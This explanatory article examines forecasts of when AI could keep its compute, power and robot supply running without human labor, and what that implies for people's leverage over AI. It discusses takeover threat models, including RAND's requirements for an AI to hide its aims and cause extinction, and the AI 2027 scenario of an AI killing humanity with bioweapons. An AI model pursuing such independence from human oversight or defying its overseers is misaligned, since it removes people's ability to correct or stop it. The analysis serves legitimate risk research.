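# When AI could sustain its own compute and power without humans: the forecasts and what they imply for human leverage

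## What would it mean for AI to run without people?

AI would be self-sufficient if AI systems, together with the machines that house, power and build them, could keep running and multiply without human labor. No such AI exists today. The idea is relevant to a long-running dispute about the dangers of advanced AI, because one common reason for doubting that AI could ever overthrow or outlive humanity is that people make, power and repair its hardware.

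### What an AI model runs on

A model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude is, physically, a large file of numbers. To answer a question or take an action, the model needs specialized chips that hold those numbers in memory and do arithmetic on them. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centers, which are large buildings full of computers. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so a data center also needs fans, pumps or chillers to carry the heat away. Engineers can run many copies of one model at once, but the supply of chips and power limits how many.

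The building depends on a long chain of industries. Miners dig quartz, and factories turn it into silicon and slice the silicon into wafers. Other factories, usually called fabs, make the wafers into chips with lithography machines, which use light to project fine patterns onto the wafers. Power plants, transmission lines and transformers deliver the electricity. Still other industries build the lithography machines and transformers and mine the materials for them. The AI production stack is all of this, including the robots or people who do the work.

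### Cotra's definition and Buterin's

The term "self-sufficient AI" comes from Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra wanted a milestone that people would argue about less than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a label that some people already apply to current models and others don't. She defines AI systems as self-sufficient if they could keep making more copies of themselves after every human suddenly died, using the chips, factories, power supply and robots already in place. They would have to be able to continue until growth reached hard physical limits.

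The deaths serve only to show where AI still depends on people. A factory with three workers may look automated, and to learn whether those three matter, we imagine them gone. Nobody can run this experiment in practice, and Cotra expects a murky period in which robots are everywhere, AI does most of the research, people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, and no one is sure how replaceable they are.

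She notes that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had offered a similar definition of AGI. In a post that ChainCatcher's *Vitalik* reproduces, Buterin described AGI as an AI powerful enough to continue civilization on its own if all humans vanished and it had a robot body. He conceded that this would be very hard to measure, but he thought it captured what most people feel separates AGI from the AI they are used to, the change from a tool that constantly relies on human input to something that can look after itself.

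Both definitions suppose that humans have disappeared, but they differ on robots. Buterin assumes the AI has a robot body and asks whether it would be intelligent enough to use it. Cotra requires that enough robots already exist in the right places, or that the surviving machines could build them. An AI could therefore count as AGI under Buterin's definition years before anything met Cotra's.

### Upkeep, replacement and growth

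Running without people involves three kinds of work, and they get harder in order.

Upkeep means repairing existing equipment and replacing parts that fail, without adding capacity. Cotra compares it to the way a living body continually fights decay. With hardware like today's, she expects it would take swarms of robots to maintain the power supply, the buildings and the machines inside them.

Spare parts run out, however, and replacement in the fuller sense means making new equipment once they have. A robot that swaps a dead server for a spare is doing upkeep. Making another server requires a fab, the fab's suppliers and the mines that supply them. Replacement therefore needs most of the production stack, which upkeep leaves idle, even if the aim is only to maintain existing capacity.

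If K is the number of working chips, f the share that fail beyond repair each year, and P the number of new chips made each year, the stock changes by P − fK each year. Good repair work lowers f, but without production the stock still shrinks. Replacement means making as many chips as fail (P = fK), and growth means making more (P > fK). In an illustrative case with a million chips, 5% of which fail for good each year, holding steady requires 50,000 new chips a year. With none, the stock halves in about thirteen and a half years. The same arithmetic applies, with different failure rates, to transformers, pumps, lithography machines and the robots themselves, and a shortage of any one of them can idle the rest.

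An AI population could grow for a while without new hardware. As Cotra points out, it could fit more copies on the same chips by training small models to imitate large ones (distillation) or by making its code more efficient. She expects those savings to run out eventually. After that, more copies require more quartz, wafers, buildings and power plants. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* similarly argues, in discussing giant computing clusters, that raising the output of one high-end product requires raising the output of every component that goes into it. The article also attributes much of the delay in such projects to the slowness of human work. Full automation would remove that cause of delay but not the need for components.

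Over the long run, AI would have to do much more than copy what human industry does now. In Cotra's account, a growing AI population would have to find new sources of energy and materials as old ones became unsustainable, cope with heat and pollution from its own factories, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, disturbances from the sun that can damage power grids. That would take new science. A population of machines that could replace everything it wore out, but never add to it, would therefore not be self-sufficient by her definition, even though it would outlive humanity.

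### Capability and deployment

Machines may be able to do a job long before they are doing it. Cotra's definition covers both capability and deployment. In her example, robots could build and maintain power plants, but companies still employ people to do it. If everyone then died, the AI systems might struggle to build and place enough robots before the grid failed, although she allows that they might find some ingenious way around the problem.

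Cotra regards this dependence on deployment as a strength of the definition, because she expects deployment to come quickly. Once AI can handle every part of its own production, she thinks AI companies, fabs and the makers of fab equipment will race to automate because it would be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She argues that the industry does not sell mainly to consumers under heavy regulation, and that its companies like new technology. AI companies are already automating their own research as fast as they can, and if a supplier is slow to automate, they can try to take over that stage of production. If the last necessary capabilities are still several years off, she expects earlier AI systems to have automated much of the production process by then, which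 should make it easy to add the newest ones.

This is most persuasive for AI laboratories and chip design, and less so further up the supply chain. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, the moderator Clara Collier asked how anyone could separate the chips and energy that serve AI from the rest of the economy. Thousands of upstream parts go into them, and for many of those parts the incentive to automate is weak. Cotra's answer was general-purpose robotics. She expects specialized machines to take over the easy physical jobs, as they did with some centuries ago, and robots trained on a very broad range of tasks to take over the rest at more or less the same time. On her view, someone would need a special reason to automate the making of a particular valve only if robots stay specialized.

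Lee expects a much longer gap, 10 to 20 years, between a working humanoid prototype with all the relevant human abilities and 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. But Cotra starts counting when AI can manage its entire production, which arguably includes making good robots, while Lee starts from the first working robot. Some of their disagreement over deployment is therefore about what counts as capability, and the rest is about how fast factories can build and repair robots.

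### The physical-barrier argument

People who doubt that AI could destroy or overpower humanity often appeal to this dependence. Their reasoning, the physical-barrier argument, can run as follows:

1. An AI system can act only while physical equipment runs it.
2. The equipment stops within a limited time unless someone or something powers it, repairs it and eventually replaces it.
3. People do part of that work, and machines could not take over their part if they stopped.
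4. An AI system whose equipment stopped would fail at whatever goal it was pursuing.
5. If an AI system defied people, they would notice and could stop work together.

Conclusion: AI cannot do away with people, or safely defy them, while it depends on their physical labor.

The two halves of the conclusion rest on different premises. The claim that AI cannot do away with people follows from the first four, because dead workers cannot make repairs, whether or not anyone had noticed a threat. The claim that AI cannot safely defy people also needs the fifth, which is about human politics and has little to do with engineering. The fourth premise fits an AI with long-term aims, but an AI whose goal was complete once the last human died would have no further use for a working power grid.

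The Roko Report, a newsletter, compares an AI system to "a comatose patient in a medical facility" whom trained staff keep alive, and lists the data centers, cooling and energy supply that people maintain for it. The newsletter argues that "the agency will rest firmly with us." The comparison describes the present fairly well, but it leaves open whether AI will always need people to maintain it.

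Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and his team examined whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or climate change. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article for Scientific American, Vermeer (2025) reports their conclusion that an AI would need four things to succeed: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep running without human support.

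Vermeer and Cotra give different reasons for the last requirement. Vermeer's is that the AI would still have to deal with the survivors after society began to collapse, and upkeep over some years might be enough for that. Cotra's is that AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also bring about their own end, and avoiding that requires at least replacement. An AI indifferent to its own survival could meet Vermeer's requirement while falling far short of Cotra's.

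The argument has a strong form, that AI cannot win because machines will always need people, and a weak form, that AI must wait because machines need people for now. Vermeer's view fits the weak form, since he considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

The strong form is hard to defend. Its best support is probably Lee's remark that the human body, which heals its own cuts and works for decades, may rest on a kind of technology that steel and plastic cannot match. He compares the problem to building a literal bird, which engineers cannot do even though they can build airplanes. But even Lee does not argue that self-sufficient AI will never come, and he supposes that sufficiently intelligent AI would find a solution. Machines running an industry also need not copy the human hand if they can redesign the equipment that hands now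 operate.

The weak form survives these objections, but it is less reassuring than it may seem. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to RAND, argues that an AI already in control could take as long as it liked, because humanity would probably not regain control. If so, dependence on human labor delays extinction but does not prevent the loss of control that comes before it. An advocate of the weak form would reply that an AI that needs human workers is not securely in control. Which side is right depends on how much power those workers have.

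### Human leverage, and why the date matters

Human leverage is the power people have over AI because they can withhold labor, electricity, parts or repairs that it needs. It requires that nothing else can supply what they withhold, and that people are willing and able to refuse. How quickly it works depends on what is withheld. Cutting the electricity stops a data center as soon as its backup supply runs out, whereas refusing to make new chips takes effect only as the old ones fail.

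The kind of work people do also matters. Cotra described to Lee an AI population that relies on unskilled people wearing head cameras and earpieces, with the AI telling them what to do. They agree that this kind of labor could suffice well before robots do, and Lee thinks it might be possible a decade or longer before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He doubts that people would put up with it. If they refused, people would still have leverage, but less than a fab engineer has today, since anyone who refused could be replaced by the next person willing to wear the earpiece. Lee's examples of work that still needs someone on site include climbing telephone poles to replace cables, moving through crawl spaces, and doing whatever the machines cannot do at a mine in Chile.

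People have less power over AI systems that benefit from their work than over systems that need it to survive. Buterin uses the term "artificial superintelligence" for the stage at which humans in the loop no longer add anything to productivity, as has happened in board games. Between self-sufficiency and that stage, people might still do a great deal of valuable work for AI systems that could survive without it. A strike would then slow these systems down without threatening their existence. People might also still be able to wreck or seize equipment, which is a different kind of power from withholding work.

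The physical-barrier argument can therefore hold only until self-sufficient AI arrives, because machines could then take over people's part of the work. The argument may fail sooner. Machines that could replace what wears out, but not grow, would be enough to defeat it, and Cotra thinks it plausible that AI could take and keep control while still relying on people for key physical tasks. The forecasts therefore give an upper limit on how long this protection can last, but they differ widely. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median is fifty.

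## When do forecasters expect it?

Few people have published a date for self-sufficient AI. Cotra and Lee have, and their dates are decades apart. Most other forecasts cover related milestones, such as AI that can do all the research at an AI company, or machines that can do every human job. We can apply those forecasts to self-sufficiency only if we add an assumption about robots and factories.

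In January 2026, Cotra forecast that self-sufficient AI would more likely than not exist within ten years and might exist within five. She thought the AI systems of early 2036 could probably keep growing for centuries without people. In a debate with Cotra later that year, Lee gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving in the next 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of never arriving. His median estimate was 50 years, or around 2076.

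### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Cotra expects companies to automate physical industry and software at the same time, as they are already trying to do, and she expects AI to become much better at learning. A robot could then take on an unfamiliar job in a mine or a chip fab without prior training, by consulting textbooks, doing the work badly at first and improving through trial and error. She also expects companies to train AI directly on the tasks that slow chip production, including tasks that rely on know-how nobody has written down, because automating them would be profitable.

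Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of them a year, but the robots are not very useful. If she is right, better AI would make existing designs useful, and the remaining constraint would be the number of robots. If factories made 10,000 adequate robots in the first year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years. That could be enough on Cotra's view, since she thinks an AI civilization of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. Mass deployment as Lee describes it starts at 100 million robots, a total the factories would pass in the fourteenth year.

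Part of Cotra's forecast does not depend on humanoids. Superintelligent systems in a data center might direct people and robots in laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee doesn't rule it out, but he thinks a technology that different could take decades to develop.

Lee is pessimistic largely because of his reporting on robots that work. Six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that carry lunch along sidewalks at four miles an hour. They seemed to work well, and he wrote that they were on the verge of being everywhere. Starship is far bigger now, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he doubts that the lack of a major breakthrough held the company back. He suspects some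 combination of engineering work on reliability, human labor for maintenance and thin profit margins.

He cites two more delays from the self-driving taxi company Waymo. Ten years ago its software handled about 99% of situations correctly, and observers found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. Waymo's cars now work, but the company still needs years to build enough of them and get regulators' approval.

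These delays have different causes, and they don't count equally against Cotra's view. Waymo's climb from 99% was slow largely because of limits in machine intelligence, which she expects to improve. Starship seems to have spread slowly because of money. Collier, the moderator, suggested that the incentive to automate the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's fabs would be much stronger. Lee agreed that building more fabs would be profitable, but he wasn't convinced that workers' physical tasks were what limited the number of fabs.

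Repair costs are a more serious problem for her case. Lee accepts that manufacturing costs fall predictably as production doubles, but he sees no comparable way to predict durability. He imagines a robot that has to return to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. Keeping 10 million such robots working would take about 520 million repairs a year, compared with a million replacements a year if each robot lasted ten years. Lee grants that an AI needing only a thousand robots could tolerate weekly breakdowns, so this objection too depends on how many robots are necessary.

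He also expects businesses to stop just short of full automation. For most tasks, a simpler robot bolted to the floor can do 90% of the work more cheaply than a humanoid, as long as someone sets the box of parts beside it. A company can automate 95 to 99% of a job, hire a person for the rest and then scale up. Output could grow enormously this way while still requiring some human workers.

### Cotra's six milestones

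That possibility affects how we define automation. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three levels of machine independence and applies each to AI research and to the AI production stack, which gives six milestones. Let Y be a sector's output with both people and AI working, M its output if all the people left, and H its output if all the AI systems were removed.

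- Adequacy: M > 0. Machines alone can produce something, however slowly.
- Parity: M > H. Losing the AI systems would cost more output than losing the people.
- Supremacy: M > Y. Output would rise if the people left.

Farming shows why adequacy is a demanding test. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, but they would fall by 100% without people, because tractors don't plant and harvest on their own. Similarly, if machines did 99% of every job in an industry but the remaining 1% were essential, M would still be zero. Lee expects this situation to last.

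Adequacy in AI production is also weaker than self-sufficiency. A chip industry that could make 1,000 chips a year without people would count as adequate, even if 50,000 chips failed that year and the AI population shrank. Production supremacy would come well after the first self-sufficient AI. Cotra thinks that by then people would be worse than useless at any physical task with a measurable result, and that every country would rely wholly on automated armed forces.

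She thinks AI research adequacy is very close. She expects it within a couple of years and would not be totally shocked if it had already happened. It may pass unnoticed, since no company would hand over its research to AI that could barely do it. Research parity could follow a couple of years later, with the equivalent of millions of AI researchers at work instead of thousands of human ones, and supremacy could come within another year. Counting from 2026, that would mean adequacy in about 2028, parity in about 2030 and supremacy in about 2031.

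She expects AI to reach the production milestones through advances in research. The resulting AI could probably learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need, including how to operate robots, mine ore and make semiconductors. The remaining work would mainly be installing AI in enough places and manufacturing enough actuators, the motors and arms through which it acts. Her January forecast allows about five years for this work after research supremacy. Nearly all of Lee's examples concern this stage, which he expects to take much longer.

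### The robot economy in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which this stage takes about two years. By mid-2028 an AI far more capable than any human is managing special economic zones in the United States, and China has similar zones. Workers in the zones build factories, following instructions they receive through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. The plan is roughly to convert existing factories to robot production, then use the robots to build better factories that make better robots. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million new robots a month.

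The writers estimate that an economy like this would double in about a year if it were wholly autonomous, and faster while it could trade with the human economy. For comparison, they estimate that a car factory today produces about its own weight in cars in under a year. In their scenario, people realize in late 2029 that they are obsolete, although a few niche industries still supply goods to the robots. In mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and its industry keeps growing. This is only plausible if the AI is self-sufficient by then.

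If robot output doubled every year from the end of 2028, the zones would make about 30 million robots before the attack, well below Lee's 100 million. The scenario therefore needs either faster growth or an industrial base that can run with fewer robots than Lee supposes.

*AI 2027* described one possible future, and its writers later stressed that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, with medians somewhat later. They have since compared the story with events, and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged that reality was moving roughly 70 to 90% as fast. If the whole story unfolded at that pace from its publication in spring 2025, the mid-2030 attack would move to between early 2031 and autumn 2032. This is only arithmetic, and it may be too generous, because the robot factories enter the story in 2028 and nothing measured so far tests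 that part.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published a successor, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In its story, superintelligence would have come in 2030 without that intervention, about two years later than in *AI 2027*.

### A 2023 forecast of under 1%

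An older estimate used a quite different method. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, entered a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization whose judges put AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The milestone was AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which the entrants took to mean under $25 an hour. They listed ten things that would have to happen and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

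| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| People invent and mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
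| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

These multiply to 0.4%. Multiplying is valid even when the steps are closely connected, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps happening. But it is easy to write down a step's ordinary probability instead.

A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of five steps has a 90% chance of success if progress is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. Each step then has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying five of those together gives 8%. The true chance that all five succeed is 30%, because each success is evidence that progress is fast, which makes the remaining steps more likely to succeed. The first step has a 60% chance, and the chances of the later steps, given that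 all earlier ones succeeded, are 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were aware of this danger and said they had avoided it. For example, they had assumed that a world on its way to such AI would build fabs and power plants far faster than today's. Still, their 60% for robots is hard to interpret. It is conditional on AI that learns faster than people and works for less than $25 an hour. If such AI arrived in 2030, it would have 13 years to help design robots, but if it arrived in 2042, it would have only one. A single figure averages over both cases, so it doesn't show how long the physical work would take once the AI was good enough, which is what we would most like to know.

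If we set the first three probabilities, which cover software and its running cost, to 100%, the robot and chip steps give 28%, and the risks of derailment reduce this to about 10%. That is not far from Lee's figure for the mid-2040s. Most of their extreme pessimism therefore came from those first three steps. Their lowest probability for any step, 16%, relied on a comparison with the computing power of the human brain that they thought could be wrong by a factor of 10,000 in either direction.

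Their milestone also differed from self-sufficiency. Machines that only had to keep themselves going would not need to undercut human wages or do the many jobs that AI production does not require. But they would have to do every essential task, whereas "nearly all valuable work" allows people to do a few. The 0.4% is part of the history of the debate, but we can't read it as a probability of self-sufficient AI by 2043.

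### Asking language models

In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) used ChatGPT to help list 21 technologies that AI would need to survive physically without people, including self-repair, spare parts, energy supply and self-replication. He then had versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rate how hard each would be to achieve, on a scale from 1 (months to several years) to 5 (possibly more than a century). The models rated each technology in four situations: full human support, remote support, no support on Earth and no support in space.

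In four of the five runs, the ratings rose as human support fell. In two of these runs, the ratings for many of the technologies were a century or more if AI had to develop them alone on Earth. In the other two, most were several decades to a century, with self-replication and ethical abilities as exceptions. Yamakawa concluded that full independence would probably take more than 100 years without human support at the current level of technology, and that it might take several decades with full support.

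The fifth run, which used Gemini, reversed the order. It rated the technologies hardest to achieve with full human support and easiest for AI working alone in space. Yamakawa suggests possible reasons for this, such as abundant solar energy and the absence of regulation. A simpler explanation is that the method is unreliable, since the other Gemini run gave the opposite result. Yamakawa himself warns against trusting these predictions too much.

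The century figure is also for AI systems that develop the technology with no human help, whereas Cotra expects people to build most of the automated industry first, for profit. The case with full support is closer to her scenario, but its estimate of "several decades" comes from a language model that was given a rating scale, which is very weak evidence. Some items on the list, such as judging matters by human ethics, are not needed to keep a power plant running.

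### Automated research, general AI and surveys

Forecasts for automating AI research are much earlier, and some have been getting earlier. The AI Futures Project tracks a milestone called the Automated Coder, reached when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives his median for full automation of AI research and development as the end of 2028.

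A simple version of the August model shows where such dates come from. Lifland and colleagues start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, which gives a date of roughly May 2028. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound for today's uplift, and starting from that value moves the date to spring 2030.

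His co-author Brendan Halstead is less confident, giving a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed slowdown would make the dates later. The project's earlier updates were unclear about whether they allowed for one. None of the milestones requires a robot, and even the project's term for general AI, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", covers only cognitive tasks.

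In a 2025 Epoch AI conversation, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman tried to connect the cognitive and physical dates. For AI that can do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people, one gave 2035, with a 90% interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050, and the other thought 2034 most likely. They supposed that companies would then need about three years to build hundreds of millions or billions of robots, which leads to 2038. Lee would allow 10 to 20 years after a fully capable prototype for a similar number. Sevilla and Edelman's three-year estimate assumes that investors spend $100 billion, then $1 trillion, then $10 trillion, so it reflects what that spending might achieve more than a study of factories.

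Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, has two long-running questions on general AI. In late July 2026, its forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second question also requires a robot that can assemble a scale-model car from instructions. The February issue of *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) had given the dates as February 2028 and July 2033.

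Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, have given later dates. According to *Futures of Intelligence*, a panel of 43 of them put the chance of AGI at 12% by 2043 and 40% by 2070. The same issue cites a review of benchmark results from 2022 to 2025, which found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress. This suggests that the panel's dates may be too late, although benchmark results are little evidence of how soon AI could run factories.

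The table sets these estimates side by side. Only Cotra's and Lee's are direct probabilities for self-sufficient AI.

| Who | Stated | Milestone | Probability and date | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | January 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Possible by early 2031; over 50% by early 2036 | Already in place, or the surviving machines can build them; other technologies possible |
| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% by about 2046; median about 2076; 10–20% never | Very large numbers of cheap, durable humanoids |
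| *AI 2027* | 2025 | AI industry continues after people die | Mid-2030, in a scenario | A million new robots a month by end of 2028 |
| Yamakawa | 2024 | 21 technologies for physical survival | Over a century without help; several decades with full support | Self-repair and self-replication |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 2023 | Nearly all valuable work for under $25 an hour | 0.4% by 2043 | Cheap and capable; 60% likely given the software |
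| Epoch AI | 2025 | All cognitive tasks, then a mass robot workforce | 2034–35, then 2038 | None at first, then hundreds of millions or more |
| Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence | 2026 | AI research adequacy, parity, supremacy | About 2028, 2030, 2031 | None |
| Kokotajlo, in Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 | None |
| Kokotajlo, in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* | 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Median end of 2028 | None |
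| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI; first general AI system | August 2028; October 2032 | None; one able to assemble a model car |
| Superforecaster panel, in *Futures of Intelligence* | By February 2026 | AGI | 12% by 2043; 40% by 2070 | Depends on the definition of AGI |

### What a change of definition does

Planned Obsolescence notes that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing its definition can easily double or triple the median time until it arrives. The effect can be far larger in surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked researchers in 2023 when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116.

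Both questions were about what would be feasible, not when companies would adopt it. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The 69-year gap is therefore hard to reconcile with any consistent view of technology. Perhaps "occupation" made respondents think of a surgeon's or plumber's whole job, and "task" of something smaller. A survey result that shifts by seven decades when the wording changes is weak evidence about when machines could run an industry.

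Lee's dates also vary by decades, but he has a defensible reason. He has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years, but his median for self-sufficiency itself is 50 years because of the time he thinks it would take to get enough good bodies.

Cotra puts the corresponding interval, from AI research supremacy to self-sufficiency, at about five years. Epoch AI's speakers allow three years for the robots, and *AI 2027* puts the interval at about two. If AI research were fully automated in 2028, Cotra would probably have to move her self-sufficiency date earlier, whereas Lee could leave his almost unchanged.

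## How many people does AI depend on now, and how long would it run without them?

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI, but she knows of no detailed map of the AI production stack. Lee agrees that the number is large but couldn't say whether it is millions or hundreds of millions. In their debate, Cotra also asked whether a future AI civilization with millions of robots might need only thousands of people for the odd jobs left over. Lee thought not, mainly because those jobs would be scattered around the world, so a few people living in one place couldn't do them all. If 100,000 mines, factories and substations each needed one person on call, that would take 100,000 people, however little each of them did.

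### Counting the workers

Official employment figures allow a rough check on how many people AI depends on, although they don't separate AI from the rest of the economy. Electricity workers make up most of that number. The IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, counted 76 million energy jobs worldwide in 2024. According to Balkan Green Energy News' *IEA, Employment in the energy sector is growing twice as fast*, 22.6 million of those workers generate, transmit, distribute or store electricity.

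The chip industry is much smaller. Regional figures from the SEMI Foundation, which trains workers for the industry, add up to about 2.2 million people, including 700,000 in China and 146,000 in Taiwan. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Processing, Hosting, and Related Services* gives the closest official American figure for data centers, 453,800 jobs in September 2026. The category covers nearly 56,000 workplaces averaging about eight people each, so most of them can't be large data centers.

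Together these three groups total about 25 million people, not counting data center workers outside the United States. Toolmakers and miners are harder to add. The trade association SEMI claims to connect 1.5 million professionals across the chip and electronics supply chain, but many of them must already be counted in the 2.2 million. The IEA includes coal, lithium, copper, cobalt and nickel mining in its 76 million, but not quartz mining.

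Most of these 25 million people serve homes, phones and cars, so in one sense the figure is far too high. If AI used 2% of the world's electricity and 10% of chip workers made AI hardware (both percentages are illustrative), its proportional share would be about 670,000 power and chip workers, or roughly a million people with data center staff included. But those workers alone couldn't keep AI running, because a transmission line that sends 2% of its power to a data center still needs repairs along its whole length.

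In another sense 25 million is too low, because it leaves out suppliers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Semiconductor and Other Electronic Component Manufacturing* (2026) gives 367,500 American jobs for February. Converge Digest's *U.S. Semi Industry Sets Sights on $701B Market with Historic Reinvestments* cites an industry estimate that chips directly and indirectly support nearly 2 million American jobs, more than five times as many. Applying the same ratio to all 25 million would give nearly 140 million. This calculation is crude because a trucking company that supplies both a fab and a power plant could be counted twice, and some "supported" jobs may not be necessary for making chips.

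The broadest count includes everyone in a modern economy. Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* points out that the rich countries of the OECD once produced nearly everything a modern economy required except some raw materials, and had fewer than a billion people until 1980. That figure includes children and retirees, and is an upper limit for the economy of that time, which couldn't make today's AI chips.

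Cotra's guess therefore fits a count of direct workers, while including suppliers could raise the number to hundreds of millions. Lee's claim that thousands are too few seems right for now on any of these counts. But we can't tell from the size of a workforce how soon its loss would affect AI. If every miner stopped work, data centers might be unaffected for months, but losing the people who run the grid would affect them within hours.

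### If everyone stopped work at once

The grid would probably fail first. Power plants have to match demand constantly. Automatic controls correct small mismatches, but operators handle larger problems, such as rerouting power around a failed line. If the mismatch grows too large, generators disconnect to protect themselves, which puts more strain on the rest.

*When the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails* estimates that without people to run the grid, North America would have scattered blackouts within 4 to 6 hours, and most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24. Una, who has worked in power plant control rooms around the world, wrote it to answer a question from a reader of The Straight Dope, a newspaper column.

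Without people, coal plants would probably fail first. Their operators have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours, and Una thought many unattended plants would shut down within 12 to 18 hours. The plants also need people to bulldoze coal onto conveyors, because the bunkers that feed the burners hold only about 8 to 24 hours of fuel. Gas pipelines might hold pressure for one to three days. Nuclear plants could perhaps run for a few days to a week, and most hydroelectric plants for days or weeks.

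Many plants could therefore run longer than the grid that connects them, but a grid failure would probably shut them down. In the North American blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants shut down within a few hours, even though operators were working to contain the failure.

Una's estimate of 24 hours is informal and dates from when coal supplied about 51% of American electricity. Coal's share has since fallen sharply, so fewer plants need that much attention, but gas has replaced much of it, and gas plants depend on pipelines. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a few.

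When the grid fails, a data center switches to batteries and then usually to diesel generators. A site with two days of diesel would run for two days unless someone delivered more. The cooling pumps and fans use the same backup power, so they would often stop when the chips did. If cooling failed earlier, the chips would overheat and shut down within minutes. Cooling rarely fails while staff maintain the equipment. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 678 unexpected interruptions at Meta, only two of them due to cooling.

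Long-distance network links also need powered equipment along the way, so a data center that still had electricity might soon be cut off from the others. Links inside the building last much longer. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their rack's switch fail each month, as do 0.051% of the switches. Both rates are under 1% a year. Because losing a switch can disconnect a whole rack, Alibaba connects each server to two switches.

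### How long the chips would last

Now suppose that power and cooling somehow continued, but nobody repaired or replaced anything in the data centers. If a constant fraction r of the surviving chips fails per year, then the number still working after t years is

N(t) = N₀e^(−rt),

where N₀ is the number at the start. Half are left when e^(−rt) = 1/2, so the half-life is ln 2 / r. At 9% a year, this is 0.693 / 0.09, or 7.7 years, nearly three thousand times as long as Una gave the grid.

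The 9% is an assumption, and published data don't establish the true rate. Most of the data come from training runs on GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip. Thousands of GPUs work in lockstep during a run, so a single fault can stop all of them. Engineers therefore record interruptions carefully, but an interruption doesn't always mean that a chip has died.

In the newest large record, from Meta, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs in each server, that is about 0.10 interruptions per GPU per year, of which faults in the GPUs' own parts, mostly their memory, account for about 0.03. Even this overstates the number of broken chips, because one bad machine can interrupt training repeatedly. Seven machines caused 37 of the interruptions. But the same paper reports a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, or 0.29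 per GPU per year.

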